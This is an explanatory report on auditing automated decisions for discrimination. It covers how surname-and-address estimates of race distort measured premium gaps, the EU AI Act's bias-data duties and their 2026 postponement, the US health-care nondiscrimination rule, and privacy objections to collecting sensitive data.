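All these comparisons require data on group membership. When an organisation has none, researchers and regulators often estimate people's membership. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, works like the formula in the tax-audit study but leaves out first names.

For example, suppose half the people with some surname are Black and half are white. One neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 of the country's Black people and 1 in every 10,000 of its white people. A resident with that surname has a probability of being Black of

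(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8.

The method assumes that surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes how the use of estimated race spread among regulators. American lenders are generally barred from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages, so regulators used estimates in a series of cases over car loans, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics doubted that such estimates could support large penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar methods.

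### How errors in estimated race distort a gap

Xin and colleagues tested the method on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter register includes self-reported race. They used names and addresses to assign each voter to the most likely group.

Of the people the method classed as Black, 74% were Black and most of the rest were white. Of those it classed as white, 11% were Black. It classed only 65% of Black voters as Black, and classed 32% as white.

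Such errors mix the groups. With only two groups, and errors unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap is

true gap × (share Black among those classed as Black − share Black among those classed as white).

With the North Carolina figures, the multiplier is about 0.74 − 0.11 = 0.63, so an auditor would measure a true gap of $10 as $6.30. A method that assigns most people to the correct group can therefore still understate a disparity by more than a third.

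The researchers then linked the voters to car insurance premiums. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race and compared the estimated groups. The gap shrank to $1.71, as the formula predicts. But when they used the actual premiums, it grew to $3.42.

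| Gap in monthly premium between Black and white voters | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Adjusted for age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Also adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

Xin and colleagues trace the increase to the method's tendency to assign people to whichever group is most common in their area. A white person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be misclassified as Black, and also faces that area's premium. Estimated race therefore partly reflects neighbourhood, which also affects the price. After adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still 31% too large.

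There is also no simple correction, because the direction of the error varied by group. Before adjustment, using estimated race overstated the gap for Black voters but understated it for Hispanic voters ($3.32 instead of $3.55) and Asian voters ($1.77 instead of $2.04).

The size of the distortion may be specific to this test. The premiums were averages for a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, and they varied only by postcode, age and sex. Postcode therefore influenced both the estimate of race and the price, which probably made the neighbourhood effect unusually strong. The data also covered only the 100 postcodes with the most voters. An outcome that depends more on the individual could instead show the shrinkage caused by mixing.

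Xin and colleagues advise treating audits based on estimated race as diagnostic tools, and point to two alternatives. An auditor can calculate the range of gaps compatible with the estimates, much as the tax researchers did with their lower and upper figures. Or a trusted third party can hold the real data on race and return only the results, which is roughly how Statistics Netherlands made the audit of Dutch student-finance checks possible. An auditor can infer little about disability from a surname or address, so there may be no usable estimate of it.

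### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. High-risk systems include many used in education, employment and public benefits.

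Other parts of the article are more directly relevant to the faults of administrative data. Providers must consider where personal data came from and why they were originally collected. They must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which for a care programme's model could mean writing down that costs stand in for needs. They must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. But the article does not specifically require a random sample or a second measurement, so a provider might examine the data carefully and still not learn which of several possible situations produced them.

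In December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, education and employment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

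A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The same regulation widened the permission to use sensitive data. A paragraph of Article 10 originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a replaces that paragraph and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. This permission already applies, unlike the duties in Article 10, but it does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias. Age and sex are not special categories, so an auditor can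 use them without Article 4a, though ordinary data protection law still applies.

The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the task. The organisation must limit reuse of the data on group membership, control access to them, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. But deletion makes it harder to repeat an audit a year later, and the ban on access by other parties may complicate using an outside auditor.

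### The American rule on health care

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

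Hospitals and others subject to the HHS rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use decision tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. The duty therefore falls on the organisation that uses a tool, even if another company built it. The search for risky tools focuses on those whose inputs measure a protected attribute. It could miss a model whose only proxy for race is postcode, although the general ban on discrimination still covers that model.

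In October 2025, a federal court struck down part of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. In a formal notice the following June, the US health department (HHS, 2026) wrote that the ruling concerned provisions on gender identity and that the other provisions remain in force, so the section on decision tools still applies.

### The privacy objection

Collecting people's ethnicity or disability to check for discrimination creates a new file that somebody could misuse. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and other organisations, warns that Article 4a could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. One of the safeguards is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, but EDRi argues that it protects detailed records poorly because AI tools can re-identify people. EDRi also sees a gap in oversight because most of the Act's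 requirements don't apply to systems that are not high-risk.

The European Disability Forum agrees that developers must find and correct bias, but in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* (2026) it objects that organisations may use information about a person's disability without consent, and will often decide for themselves whether they need it. Disabled people could end up supplying valuable data, such as recordings of atypical speech, without payment or control over the result. More than 80 children's organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the final text does not exclude it.

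The European Union argues in the regulation's preamble that detecting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. It adds that harmful bias also arises outside high-risk systems, for example in tools that assess applications for public permits. Europe's data protection authorities took a middle position in January 2026. They recommended that data processing to detect bias remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to National Law Review.

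The American tax audits and the Dutch student-finance checks support the European Union's main point. In both cases, the lack of data on race or origin made the disparities harder to discover but did not protect anyone from them.

But the Dutch case also shows that the agency making the decisions does not have to hold the sensitive data itself. An organisation has a weaker case for collecting the data itself if a trusted body such as Statistics Netherlands already has them. The critics' concern about oversight is hard to dismiss when no such body exists, because the organisation that wants the data also writes the record of why it needed them.
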